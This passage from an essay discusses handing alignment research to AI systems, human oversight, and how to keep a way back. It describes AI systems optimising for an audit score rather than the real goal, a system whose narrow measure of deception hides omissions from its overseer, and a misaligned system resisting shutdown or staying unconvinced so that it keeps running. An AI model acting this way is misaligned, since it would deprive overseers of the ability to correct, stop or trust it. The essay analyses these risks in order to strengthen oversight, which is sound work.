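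In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Of the experiments in these reports, this came closest to having one generation of models align the next. But Sonnet 5 optimised for the Petri score, so a high score is weaker evidence here than in the main study, where the agents optimised for other tests. The early version had also received some alignment training beforehand.

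These results all come from problems that already had a test. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Some failures have no test yet, because they are new or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, so agents working on them would have no score to improve.

### Is setting the priorities enough?

In September 2026 OpenAI said that its automated research assistant worked under human direction and that "people still set our research priorities". Setting priorities may give people a real share in the decisions, depending on where the other inputs to those decisions come from.

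Suppose Nadia runs safety research at an AI company and decides that reducing deception matters most. An AI system proposes three projects and predicts how well each would work. She picks the most promising one, the system carries it out, and a closely related system reports that deception has fallen by 80%. If she had put privacy first, the system would have done different work, so her priority had an effect, as Ines's view of hearing loss did.

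But the system may count only false statements as deception, while Nadia also meant true statements chosen to mislead. Its proposals, predictions and final score would all leave those out, and she would see no sign of the omission. She may have chosen only the project's name, and even her decision to prioritize deception may not have been independent if she made it because the system's survey listed deception as the most common problem.

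Bowkis and colleagues expect human researchers to end up like a funding body, choosing between proposals and judging the results. Funding bodies influence science, but they usually have competing applicants and outside referees, whereas Nadia has only one applicant, the AI system, which also wrote the referee's report.

Her priorities would count for more if she controlled at least one other part of the process. She could write some of the tests herself, including a few with misleading true statements, or she could ask people outside the company to write them. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people chose the ten problems and the tests, and read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each test before using it. This work gave them more influence over the result than the research ideas did. They would lose much of that influence if AI systems also designed the tests, which Bowkis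 and colleagues expect to happen later.

### Deciding once, with a way back

A patient can't take part in the decisions her surgeon makes while she is unconscious, but the two of them can decide jointly beforehand that he should make them, within limits they have discussed. People could hand over alignment research in a similar way. Nadia, her colleagues and perhaps a regulator could agree to let a system run certain research for six months, and set out what it may do and when it must stop. They would have decided together to rely on the results, although the results themselves would not be joint decisions.

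Someone who can't check a thousand results from an AI system may still have time to examine very carefully the evidence for a single decision to defer to it. But if that evidence also comes mainly from the system, the decision is still circular. This adds to the case for deferring to a weaker system, because people can judge more of its work for themselves.

Handing alignment research to an AI system should require more agreement than stopping it. In de Kenessey's terms, everyone involved should have to ratify the proposal to start, so that nobody's silence counts as agreement. Stopping should not require a challenge that convinces everyone, because then the system's supporters, or the system itself if it had a say, could keep it running by remaining unconvinced. It would be safer to let any one of several people stop the work, and to have permission for it expire unless they renewed it.

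Redwood Research also wants people to be able to take back control, so the systems should accept modification or shutdown through an official channel and leave long-term questions of value, such as how to govern the world, to people. But under full deference, people can no longer force a misaligned system to stop. They can take back control only if the system complies, and whether it would is part of what the alignment research was supposed to establish. If people could enforce an agreement against a system that resisted, the deference would be partial.

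Even an enforceable right to stop can't undo the release of a dangerous successor, and nobody will use it if the safety assessments are wrong but reassuring. The company would be responsible for the handover, but most of the people at risk would never have agreed to it, whereas Ines could at least refuse treatment.

The people who take the research back must also still be able to do it. Nadia could test this by stopping the system for a month, while she still can, and asking her researchers to continue from its files. If they can't tell what it was doing or why, they should learn that before they depend on being able to take over.
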